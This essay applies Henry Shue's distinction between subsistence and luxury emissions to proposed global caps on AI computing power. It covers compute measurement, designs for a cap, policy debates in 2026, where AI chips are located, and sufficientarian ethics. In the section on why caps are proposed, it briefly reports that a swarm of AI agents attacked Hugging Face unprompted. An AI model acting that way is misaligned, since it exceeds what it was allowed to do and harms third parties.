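# Subsistence and Luxury Uses of Computing Power under Global Limits on AI

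## Global limits on AI computing and who has the computers now

A global compute cap is an international limit on AI computing. Governments could limit the size of the computations that create AI models, the chips that do the computing, or the way companies divide their computing between improving models and serving customers. No such cap is in force. A cap would affect very different users. A health ministry in a low-income country might run an AI model that helps nurses in rural clinics interpret symptoms and choose a treatment. A laboratory in California might be training a model more capable than any that now exists. Both need the same kind of chip, so a carelessly written limit could treat them alike. Should the limit protect the ministry's use before it restricts the laboratory's, and can a rule be written that separates the two? In 1993, the philosopher Henry Shue made a similar distinction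 between greenhouse gas emissions that people need in order to live and emissions that serve luxuries. Nobody appears to have applied it to computing power in detail.

### What a cap would limit

Compute means the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems. Analysts measure it either as operations done or as chips available. The unit for operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent: the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia, about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (a fairly coarse way of storing numbers that suits AI work). A simple product connects the two measures:

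total FLOP = number of chips × top speed per chip × fraction of top speed achieved × seconds

If chips achieve 40% of their top speed, a developer with 100,000 H100s would finish a computation of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while a developer with 1,000 would need eight years. Limiting chips therefore slows a large computation without strictly forbidding it.

Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six, because training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Frontier training, which aims to match or surpass the best existing models, takes an enormous amount of computation because it puts trillions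 of tokens through a very large model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material, and it usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

The laboratory and the ministry may both use computing power for training and inference. The ministry may want to fine-tune its model on clinic notes in a local language, which is training. The laboratory does a great deal of inference, both for paying customers and to run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments for its next model.

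A cap on training runs limits the number of FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. It would stop the laboratory's project but barely affect the ministry, since inference does not count towards the cap and ordinary fine-tuning would stay far below it. Because training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, so the cap has to keep falling.

A limit on chips restricts how many a country or company may hold, or where it may keep them, for instance only in registered data centres that inspectors can visit. Chips are easier to count than computations because they are physical objects, but the same chip can train a frontier model one day and serve clinics the next. This limit would affect the ministry directly, because it could make hardware scarcer and more expensive or require the ministry to rent machines in another country.

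The remaining approach limits the share of its chips that a company may devote to capabilities R&D (the research, experiments and training that make AI systems more capable), but not the total number of chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that the United States require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference (running models for outside users) and at least 25% on safety work, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the split. They would not have to judge whether a given experiment concerned safety, because the companies would have to publish nearly all the code and outputs from the safety share, and a company gains little by hiding capabilities research where its rivals can read it. Raising the inference requirement to 100% would amount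 to a pause. Lifland and colleagues wrote for American regulators but thought the same options promising for an international agreement. A cap like this might help the ministry, since it would push companies to sell more inference and probably lower the price, but it would not make them sell to clinics rather than to banks.

### Why people propose caps

Most people who favour limits fear that AI is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing a growing part of the work of building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks it could outpace human understanding. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging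 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A slowdown would give researchers time to improve those methods. Limiting compute is an obvious way to slow AI down because, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out, frontier research, training and inference all depend on large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. One company in that chain, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

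### Where things stand in December 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, most of them at Anthropic or OpenAI, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Lifland and colleagues). They did not name a limit or ask for a slowdown to begin.

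Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

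President Trump rejected the idea several times that month. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that all the country needed was a "smart president" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Two weeks later, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he likened fears about AI to the "hoax" of climate change and said that he would rather not work with China on the technology while the United States was ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, but he also announced a voluntary accord with the heads of AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers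 with tech executives*). Despite his reluctance to work with China, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has since applauded.

In his latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last matters most for compute caps. In September he had suggested two ways to pace the frontier, one of which was to limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slowdown, now prefers the other, under which a qualified agency would block models that reach a given level of capability without safety and security to match. As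 Parekh (2026) summarises his reasoning in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, such thresholds reward companies for making models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows them down. Under capability thresholds the ministry would keep its chips but would worry instead about which models it could still get.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days extremely feeble and compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand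 Canyon who offers to slow down by a few kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

Two other announcements came on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that it gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement. In London, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of them limits compute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The Democrats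 take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, speakers from developing economies warned that regulation could stifle progress that had barely begun. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," said Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He said countries had to be able to seize the opportunities first. His view is understandable given how computing hardware is distributed.

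### Where the computers are

Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate any total is out of date within months, so shares of the total are more useful.

The newest estimates by country come from the research group Epoch AI, which in October 2026 used customs records and data on domestic chip production to estimate where chips have gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined. Epoch AI's older *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15% as of May 2025. It measured the performance of large clusters of chips, so China's lower share in the newer data may reflect the change of method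 rather than a real decline.

An American company can own a data centre in Malaysia or Ireland, so ownership has to be counted separately from location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, but this leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would bring the Chinese share close to 10%.

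The evidence for poorer regions is much thinner. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) states that Africa and Latin America together account for 3% of global AI compute capacity, but it cites no source, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication of scale. If it is about right, the two regions together have some 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million. Brookings also states that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI. The origin of that figure is clearer, since *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attributes it to researchers at the University of Oxford.

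Africa has less than 1% of global computing power, according to remarks by Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics, reported in April in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026). Zibi put the continent's live data centre capacity at 500 to 600 megawatts. That figure covers all data centres, most of which do ordinary computing rather than AI work. The world's AI chips alone needed more than 10,000 megawatts in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

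The best figures by income group are again for data centres in general. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location centres, where many customers rent space for their own machines, as of June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These numbers probably understate the concentration of AI compute, because they omit the giant facilities that the big American companies build for themselves. The World Bank also reports that middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but only 1% of the computing capacity of the 500 most powerful supercomputers.

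An international agreement that froze chip stocks at current levels would preserve this pattern. A limit on frontier training would not necessarily do so, and it might have little effect on the ministry, since Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably goes to things other than the leading developers' work. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are about a tenth of the world total.

Hardware shares also exaggerate how far poorer countries are cut off from AI. Many machines are open to remote customers through cloud services, so a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions. The ministry could run its model on rented chips in Frankfurt or Virginia and own none. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, according to a Microsoft report that Brookings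 cites. That ratio is less than two to one, while the ratio for machines is hundreds or thousands to one. But a ministry that rents depends on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's export rules. Under a global cap, it would also depend on how that government divided a limited supply.

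## Shue's argument for putting subsistence emissions first

Climate negotiators had to consider how to divide limited emissions long before anyone proposed to cap computing power. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed a framework convention on climate change that set no binding limits on emissions, so they still had to decide what should follow. One option was a comprehensive treaty that would cover every greenhouse gas and let countries make cuts wherever they cost least. Henry Shue, then at Cornell University, argued in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) that this approach could be efficient and still grossly unjust.

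There is a good case for making the cheapest emissions cuts first, but Shue objected that this approach ignores what the emissions are for. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, and scientists can convert other gases, such as methane from rice fields and cattle, into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Making the cheapest cuts first therefore prevents the same damage for less money. *Allocating the Costs of the Climate Crisis* describes broad agreement on this order of cuts and adds that many of the cheapest are in the developing world. In Shue's view, this treats a poor farmer's methane as interchangeable with the exhaust from a rich commuter's car. According to Hayward (2019), in *Meeting human need under ecological constraints*, the work of Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain inspired Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions. These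 two Indian environmentalists had objected to equating such emissions in 1991.

Shue sorted the disputes over a treaty into four questions:

1. Who should pay to prevent the warming that is still avoidable?
2. Who should pay to cope with the warming that will happen anyway?
3. What distribution of wealth would let countries bargain fairly over the first two questions?
4. How should the world share out the emissions themselves, both in the long run and on the way there?

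The distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions answers the fourth question, about emissions, but it also limits the acceptable answers to the first, about costs. A rule that puts the cheapest cuts first determines where the cuts happen, but not who pays for them. A rich country could pay a farmer to grow rice differently, and if the payment covered everything the farmer lost, there would be little to object to. Shue's objection is therefore strongest when poor people bear the cost themselves or the promised compensation never arrives.

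For each question, Shue also distinguished fault-based from no-fault principles. Under a fault-based principle, whoever caused the problem pays, while a no-fault principle assigns costs on another basis, such as ability to pay. Protecting subsistence emissions doesn't require finding anyone at fault, because people qualify for protection based on need.

### From a fixed total to a priority

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

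1. The world has to stop total emissions from growing, and probably has to reduce them.
2. With the total fixed, whatever one person emits beyond a fair share comes out of somebody else's share.
3. Some emissions meet vital needs, while others serve inessential or even frivolous wants.
4. As long as fossil fuel is the only energy poor people can afford, they cannot meet their vital needs without emitting, and they will have to emit more to escape poverty.
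5. It is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries.
6. A rule that considers only cost will sometimes ask exactly that.

A fair treaty therefore has to protect the emissions that people need for survival or a decent life, and require cuts to other emissions first, even where those cuts cost more.

In *After You*, Shue (1994) developed the first two premises by sorting supplies into four kinds. Governments can create money at will. People can produce more paper or more jobs if they invest and conditions cooperate. Sunlight is natural and practically unlimited. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is also natural, but it is limited and people can do little to enlarge it. When a supply is limited in this way, it matters a great deal who gets which portion. Computing power is like paper, because manufacturers can build more chips. Premise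 2 would hold for compute only because governments had chosen to fix the total, and as far as safety allowed, they could choose a total large enough to include the protected uses.

Shue relied on figures from Thomas Drennen's 1993 dissertation, according to which the industrialised countries had 15.7% of the world's people and produced 48.5% of its carbon emissions. The developing countries, excluding China, had 51.9% of the people and produced 14.9% of the emissions. If these developing countries doubled their emissions, the industrialised countries would have to cut theirs by about 31% to keep the world total constant without cuts elsewhere.

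Shue thought, at least at the time, that no one needed to know exactly where a fair share ends to see that industrialised countries had exceeded theirs. He compared this to tennis, where people can argue about a ball that lands near the line, but one that lands among the spectators is out. Emissions per person in the industrialised world were about ten times those in developing countries, which Shue considered clearly excessive. He also held that a country that exceeds its fair share does wrong even before any treaty exists, so it cannot offer to stop as a concession in the bargaining. Threatening to continue would be "simple bullying". The tennis comparison is convincing as a judgement on the overall pattern, but it is less help to an official who has to decide whether a particular motorcycle or data centre qualifies for an exemption.

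### Why subsistence comes first

Most readers will accept premise 5 without argument, but Shue had already defended a stronger claim in his book *Basic Rights* (1980). Nickel's *Poverty and rights* quotes Shue's definition of subsistence, which covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and "minimal preventative health care". Education is not on the list, though Shue cites a 1977 speech in which the American Secretary of State Cyrus Vance included it among "vital needs". Anyone who wants to protect the computing that schools use must either set a more generous threshold than Shue did in 1980 or show that education secures the things on his list.

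Shue held that a moral right typically gives a person rational grounds for a justified demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of something, such as food or physical safety, against standard threats. These are common, predictable dangers that a society can do something about. A government that proclaims a right to food but makes no arrangements for a bad harvest has not met the demand. Shue harshly criticized a 1979 policy panel that endorsed a right to food, shelter and medical care "when resources are available". He asked whether anyone had to make an effort to find the resources, or whether the poor would get whatever was left after business as usual.

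Shue calls a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is one such right. If the police may beat people for attending a meeting, those people do not enjoy freedom of assembly, even if the constitution promises it. Shue argued that subsistence is also a basic right, because hunger and preventable illness can stop people from exercising their other rights, and whoever controls their food can pressure them into giving those rights up. From this he drew three duties: to avoid depriving people of subsistence, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have already lost it. A climate treaty that made cooking fuel unaffordable would violate the first duty, even if nobody intended any harm.

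The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected to Shue that people could surely still enjoy a right not to be tortured in a society that guarantees no one food. The natural reply is that the right is insecure if a starving person can be made to accept ill-treatment in exchange for a meal. That reply has some force, but a well-enforced ban on torture might protect the hungry as well as the fed, so Shue's claim that every other right depends on subsistence is probably too strong. The climate argument still holds, because it requires only the modest claim that one person's subsistence outweighs another's luxury.

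### A carbon price and a cooking stove

According to an article on E-IR, an international relations website, governments have two standard tools for cutting emissions at the lowest cost. A carbon tax charges emitters for each tonne, while a cap-and-trade scheme limits total emissions and requires emitters to buy tradable permits. Both put a price on a tonne of emissions, whatever its purpose. An invented example shows how a uniform price of $100 a tonne could affect two very different fuel users if kerosene and petrol both cost $1 a litre beforehand.

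| | Poor household | Rich driver |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Fuel used before the charge | 120 litres of kerosene | 2,000 litres of petrol |
| Emissions before the charge | 0.3 tonnes | 4.6 tonnes |
| Charge per litre | $0.25 | $0.23 |
| Fuel given up | 24 litres (20%) | 20 litres (1%) |
| Emissions avoided | 60 kg | 46 kg |

The household can spend only $120 a year on cooking fuel. At $1.25 a litre, that buys 96 litres, which leaves it short by about ten weeks' worth of cooking. The driver pays about $455 more, less than half a per cent of income, and skips a few trips. The household makes the larger cut, although it emitted about a fifteenth as much as the driver before the charge.

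Economists describe this outcome as efficient because each buyer stops at the point where one more litre is no longer worth its price. For each of them, at that point:

well-being from the last litre = price per litre × well-being from the last dollar

A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income. On that assumption, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to the household as to the driver. Since the two now pay almost the same price per litre, the last litre each buys is also worth about a hundred times as much to the household. The two litres still have almost the same market value, because market value depends on what people will pay, and poor people cannot pay much for anything. The cut that costs least in market terms can therefore do the most harm.

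Now suppose that the government lets every household buy 120 litres of cooking fuel without paying the charge. Each household cooks as before. But if ten such households share a cap with one driver, the driver must now make the whole cut of 646 kg by giving up 14% of the petrol instead of 1%. To achieve this, the charge on petrol would have to rise well above $100 a tonne. The policy becomes more expensive, but Shue's point is that the extra expense falls on someone who can give up driving and still eat.

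A good economic reply to this is that the government could keep the uniform price and share the revenue equally. In the example, each of the eleven parties would receive almost $70, more than twice the $30 that the household needs to buy all its fuel at the new price. The family could cook as before or put the money towards a better stove, so cash is better than a fuel allowance if the family actually receives it. It might in a country with a working benefits system. In a world carbon market, however, the driver and the household probably live in different countries, and a treaty that only sets a price doesn't oblige anyone to send the money across the border. *Basic Rights* demands a social guarantee, which here means that the protection has to be in the rules before the price takes effect.

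Shue presented a retrospective paper on the distinction to a political theory seminar in Edinburgh in 2017. Yuki Iwaki's report of the session, PTRG (2017), mentions that the protection could take the form of emission permits that the holder may use but not sell. A ban on sales would stop a government short of cash from selling foreign motorists the permits its citizens need for cooking. It would also stop a family from selling permits it did not need. Someone at the seminar asked whether such permits could meet people's differing needs.

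### Avoidable necessities

Premise 4 depends on which energy sources people can afford, and Shue saw early that this could change. In *After You* he wrote that the choice between growth and lower emissions exists only because of the failure to invest in alternatives to fossil fuel and to make fossil fuel users pay the full costs. He later called many emissions avoidable necessities. A family with only a kerosene stove has to emit to eat, but it would not have to if someone had made clean electricity affordable. A permit to burn kerosene is therefore a second-best protection for a family that needs affordable clean electricity.

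By the time of the Edinburgh seminar, Shue was explicit that people have a human right to subsistence, not to emissions. They should have a legal right to emit only where society cannot provide for subsistence in any other way. On this reasoning, the health ministry that wants an AI model for its rural nurses has a claim to working clinics, and to chips only to the extent that the clinics cannot work without them.

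In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue explained that he had devised the distinction in 1992 for people so poor that fossil fuel was the only energy they could afford, so that cap-and-trade would not price them out. Non-carbon energy can now be just as affordable, but one reason to keep the distinction is that this change is unfinished. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no means of enforcement, so critics need a moral standard for judging the targets. Shue favoured the Climate Equity Reference Framework, which compares what countries offer with what they ought to do. McKinnon explains in *Climate justice in the endgame for two degrees* (2019) that the framework leaves room for subsistence emissions in countries below a development threshold. It requires rich countries to reduce their luxury emissions and pay for renewable energy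 in poorer ones.

Shue's other reason is that if countries cut emissions too slowly now, they will have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air later. Many scenarios rely on growing crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide released by burning them. Hayward quotes Shue's figure that this would take an area of land one to two times the size of India. Those crops would compete with food crops for land and water, so a climate policy could threaten poor people's subsistence even if it didn't restrict their emissions.

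The revision weakens the original argument in one respect. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* (2019) asks whether the distinction can still explain why climate policy should shield the poor from its costs. Where clean energy is available and affordable, a country's need for energy no longer justifies burning coal. A poor country's protection then rests on the claim that someone else should pay for the switch, which belongs to Shue's first question, about costs, rather than his fourth. Hayward is less sure that the switch is as cheap as it looks, because falling prices can hide uncounted human and ecological harm.

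### Enough for everyone, or equal shares

Shue's argument belongs to a family of views that philosophers call sufficientarianism. Sufficientarians think it is especially important, morally, that everyone has enough, whether or not everyone has the same amount. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Emissions Sufficientarianism*, defines the climate version as the view that each person has a moral right to the emissions they need to have enough. Its main rival is the equal per capita view, according to which total emissions should be limited and everyone should get an equal share.

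Suppose two people have 4 tonnes of emissions to divide. One needs 3 tonnes because they live in a cold region and rely on electrical medical equipment, while the other needs 1. Equal shares give them 2 tonnes each, so the first falls short and the second has a tonne to spare. A sufficientarian would give them 3 and 1. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, uses such differences in needs for heating, medical equipment and transport for disabled people to show that a concern for basic needs cannot justify equal shares. Caney favours equality in the distribution of goods overall and rejects it only for emissions taken separately. A defender of equal shares can answer that the second person could sell the spare tonne to the first, but then the first has to buy something essential and may not have the money.

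Shue did not ask for strict equality either. Hickey (2023) quotes his proposal that emissions be divided "somewhat more equally than they currently are".

Sufficientarians disagree about how much is enough and what to do with the remainder. In a 2008 book, Steve Vanderheiden set the threshold at basic human functioning. Caney set it higher in 2009, at a minimally decent standard of living. If the two people in the example had 6 tonnes between them, they would need 4 and have 2 left over. Vanderheiden would divide those 2 tonnes equally, while Caney would auction them and spend the proceeds on promoting justice. Duus-Otterstrom calls both positions weak sufficientarianism and defends a strong version, under which nobody may emit the remaining 2 tonnes.

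In practice, subsistence emissions may use up everything the world can safely emit. Caney argues that whether anything is left over depends on how high the subsistence threshold is, how much people rely on fossil fuel to reach it, and how much the world can safely emit. Whether a compute floor left anything over would depend on three similar quantities, with chips in place of fossil fuel. If subsistence emissions alone exceed the safe total, the right to them comes into question, and *The limit of climate justice* concludes that Shue's version of the protection must then be abandoned.

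Duus-Otterstrom's case for the strong version is precautionary. Nobody knows how many people will need fossil fuel to meet their basic needs, or for how long. If the present generation uses up the safe margin on things it could do without, future people may have to choose between their own subsistence and very dangerous climate change. It would be wrong to impose that risk for inessential reasons. This argument holds even if the safe margin is not yet exhausted, which makes it easier to defend than Lukas Tank's claim that any significant quantity of luxury emissions now does grave harm. But it depends on an assumption about how badly the move away from fossil fuel might go, and Duus-Otterstrom leaves open how pessimistic that assumption should be.

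Scarcity would not justify applying this reasoning to computing. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a tonne that nobody emits today leaves room for someone to emit it later, but an hour of computing that nobody uses today is lost. A ban on inessential computing would have to be justified by the danger of the computing itself.

A ban on all inessential emissions might wreck the economy. Duus-Otterstrom replies that if sudden cuts threatened people's livelihoods, the emissions that prevented this would themselves count as subsistence emissions. This saves the view but makes the category very broad, because almost any industry, including yacht building, could argue that its workers' families depend on it.

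The strong view is also hard on countries that have emitted little. Duus-Otterstrom imagines a group that has emitted almost nothing, is still well within its equal share, and wants to keep up an affluent way of life when any further emissions would push the climate past a dangerous tipping point. An equal division would seem to permit the group's emissions, but strong sufficientarianism forbids them. In that extreme case the prohibition seems right. In ordinary cases, the strong view would guarantee poor countries enough to live on but deny them the further growth that rich countries have already had. Shue acknowledged in *After You* that even his milder proposal demanded much of people who had never known plenty, because it asked them to accept limits on "their own children's dreams". The former Mongolian president was asking for more than a guaranteed minimum when he told the Shanghai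 conference that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities of AI.

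## When a use of compute counts as subsistence

Even the smaller demand, for a guaranteed minimum of computing, needs a rule for deciding what belongs in it. Some environmental writers already rank computing by importance. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that when electricity or water is short, data centres should not treat all workloads as equally necessary. The hard part is saying which ones are necessary. For emissions, the most exact answer comes from Duus-Otterström (2023), in *Subsistence Emissions and Climate Justice*. Emissions are subsistence emissions if, and only if, they meet two conditions:

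1. They satisfy a vital interest.
2. At the time, there is no reasonable alternative that would satisfy the same interest with fewer emissions.

Subsistence compute, by analogy with subsistence emissions, is the least compute needed to satisfy a vital interest when no reasonable alternative uses less.

Satisfying an interest here means meeting it to an adequate level. Food is a vital interest, but as Duus-Otterström points out, the emissions from gluttonous overeating are not subsistence emissions. Computing could likewise qualify as subsistence if it brought a clinic up to an acceptable standard, but would not if it made an excellent hospital slightly better.

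A use of compute can count as subsistence no matter who owns the machines. Duus-Otterström allows one person's emissions to count as subsistence emissions because someone else needs them, so a data centre in Virginia would be doing subsistence computing while it answered a nurse in Malawi. Training and inference can each count if they meet both conditions.

### Which interests are vital

Philosophers disagree about the first condition. On the survival view, vital interests include only a life of average length without serious impairment. On the decency view, they include whatever a minimally good life requires. Duus-Otterström takes from Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel the example of a flight to another continent for a brother's wedding. The flight doesn't meet the condition on the survival view but may meet it on the decency view, since being able to attend central family events may be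 part of a minimally good life. Duus-Otterström concludes that the definition is clear enough and that the doubt is about which interests are vital.

Some health care counts as subsistence on both views. Shue's list covers only preventive care, so a strict reader might protect the computing used to run a vaccination campaign but not the computing that helps a nurse treat pneumonia. Rivera's *Subsistence Rights* (2011) includes medical care without that restriction. The wider reading makes more sense even on the survival view, because untreated pneumonia kills people whether or not it was preventable.

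The survival and decency views differ on schooling. People can live long and healthy lives without learning to read, so on the survival view a school's computing qualifies only if it indirectly protects health. The decency view is broader, and Nickel places ignorance beside hunger and preventable disease among the problems that economic rights should address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes several theories of need that include education. David Braybrooke, for instance, asks what people need to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. David Miller separates basic needs, such as food, which people have in any society, from societal needs, which depend on the society they live in and include literacy wherever technology is advanced.

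Public administration is on none of these lists. Nobody has a vital interest in a well-run registry in itself, but people may lose their pensions or their land without one. Reglitz (2023) argues in *The socio-economic argument for the human right to internet access* that if people have a right to something, and cannot in practice enjoy it without some further thing, there are strong reasons to grant them a right to the further thing as well. People have a right to a nationality, for example, because stateless people have no government to protect them. On this reasoning, whether a government's computing counts as subsistence depends on the function it serves. Computing used to pay nurses or deliver food aid would count, but computing used to promote tourism would not.

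A ministry might ask for more by arguing that a general AI assistant helps every office, even though it is essential to none. Reglitz accepts this kind of argument for a free press, which citizens could in theory replace by attending trials and following politics themselves. But the argument works only for something that is the most effective way to support a whole range of rights once all its drawbacks are counted, and Reglitz thinks few things are. The internet may qualify, but an office assistant that drafts letters probably doesn't, at least while clerks can still draft them.

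The decency view seems the better choice for a compute cap, as long as the protected uses stay well away from frontier training. With emissions, a generous threshold means more warming, so Duus-Otterström finds a right to contribute to harm easier to defend when the threshold is low. But an hour spent running an existing reading tutor adds very little to the dangers that a compute cap is meant to reduce, so the decency view would do less harm when applied to compute than to carbon.

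### When an alternative is reasonable

The second condition requires asking how life would go without the compute. Colton (2023) argues in *To Have a Need* that needing a thing means that the quality of one's life depends on it counterfactually. For a clinic that uses a large AI model, the realistic substitutes are a smaller model, ordinary software or more staff.

Suppose a nurse's question and its answer total 2,000 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, or about four seconds on one H100 at 40% of its top speed. A model with 8 billion parameters needs a fiftieth of that. If the small model's advice is just as safe, only 2% of the large model's compute counts as subsistence. If the small model misses dangerous cases that the large one catches, it is not an alternative, and all of the large model's compute counts. *The Dignity-Centric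 Stack* (2026) suggests the first situation is common. It attributes much of the apparent need for frontier-scale compute to business models built on advertising and surveillance, rather than to the tasks users want done.

Ordinary software is often enough too. Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, applied a similar test to real chatbot use. They called a query unnecessary if a tool without AI could give comparable help with fewer resources. They sampled questions about software from a public collection of a million conversations, discarded the unusable ones, and sorted the remaining 148 by hand. They judged 64 (43%) to be factual questions with standard answers, which a search engine or a manual could supply. The share is probably lower for chatbot use in general, because their filter kept only prompts in which a sentence began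 with a word like "what", "how" or "explain". They also had to create a middle category for queries that merely save the user some effort, since whether those are necessary is subjective. An inspector applying the definition query by query would face the same problem thousands of times a day.

Human staff are a stranger alternative, because a doctor uses almost no computing. Read strictly, the second condition would disqualify nearly every use of AI, since enough trained people could do most of the same work. Whether a use meets the condition then depends on the word "reasonable", which Duus-Otterström includes so that the definition does not demand too much. For example, someone in a remote area could perhaps meet all their needs by bicycle, but it may be too much to expect them never to drive.

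It is unreasonable to insist on an alternative to compute that would arrive too late. A medical school that opens this year will produce no doctors for several years. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, make a similar point about institutional reform, which may take decades. They conclude that technology is often the best feasible way to secure a right even where it is not the only way, because the other ways exist in theory but are probably out of reach. It is also unreasonable to insist on an alternative that people could afford only by giving up another vital interest, as when a district would have to close its water programme to hire the extra nurses. Finally, the alternative must save enough compute to justify the burden it imposes. Sending a patient on a day's walk to see a doctor would not meet this condition if it saved only four seconds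 of one chip's time.

### Rich users, poor users and dependence on AI

Under this definition, rich countries have subsistence uses too. Duus-Otterström notes that almost everyone produces some subsistence emissions. Similarly, if a German emergency service could not get ambulances to patients in time without AI, it would have the same kind of claim as a rural clinic. The two differ in who should pay. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner compensation. Duus-Otterström similarly argues that people who can make up for their subsistence emissions without endangering their own vital interests have a duty to do so. In the same way, Germany could keep using AI for its ambulances and still have to help pay for the clinic's computing.

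A lot of computing in poor countries is not subsistence compute. A government may use its chips to make flattering videos of the president, and a bank may use them to decide who sees its advertisements. Duus-Otterström rejects any definition of subsistence emissions based on the emitter's poverty, because poor people who chose to burn coal despite having free, abundant renewable energy would still count as producing them. A treaty that exempted countries by income might be easier to run, but it would protect luxury uses in poor countries and leave out the computing that ambulances rely on in rich ones.

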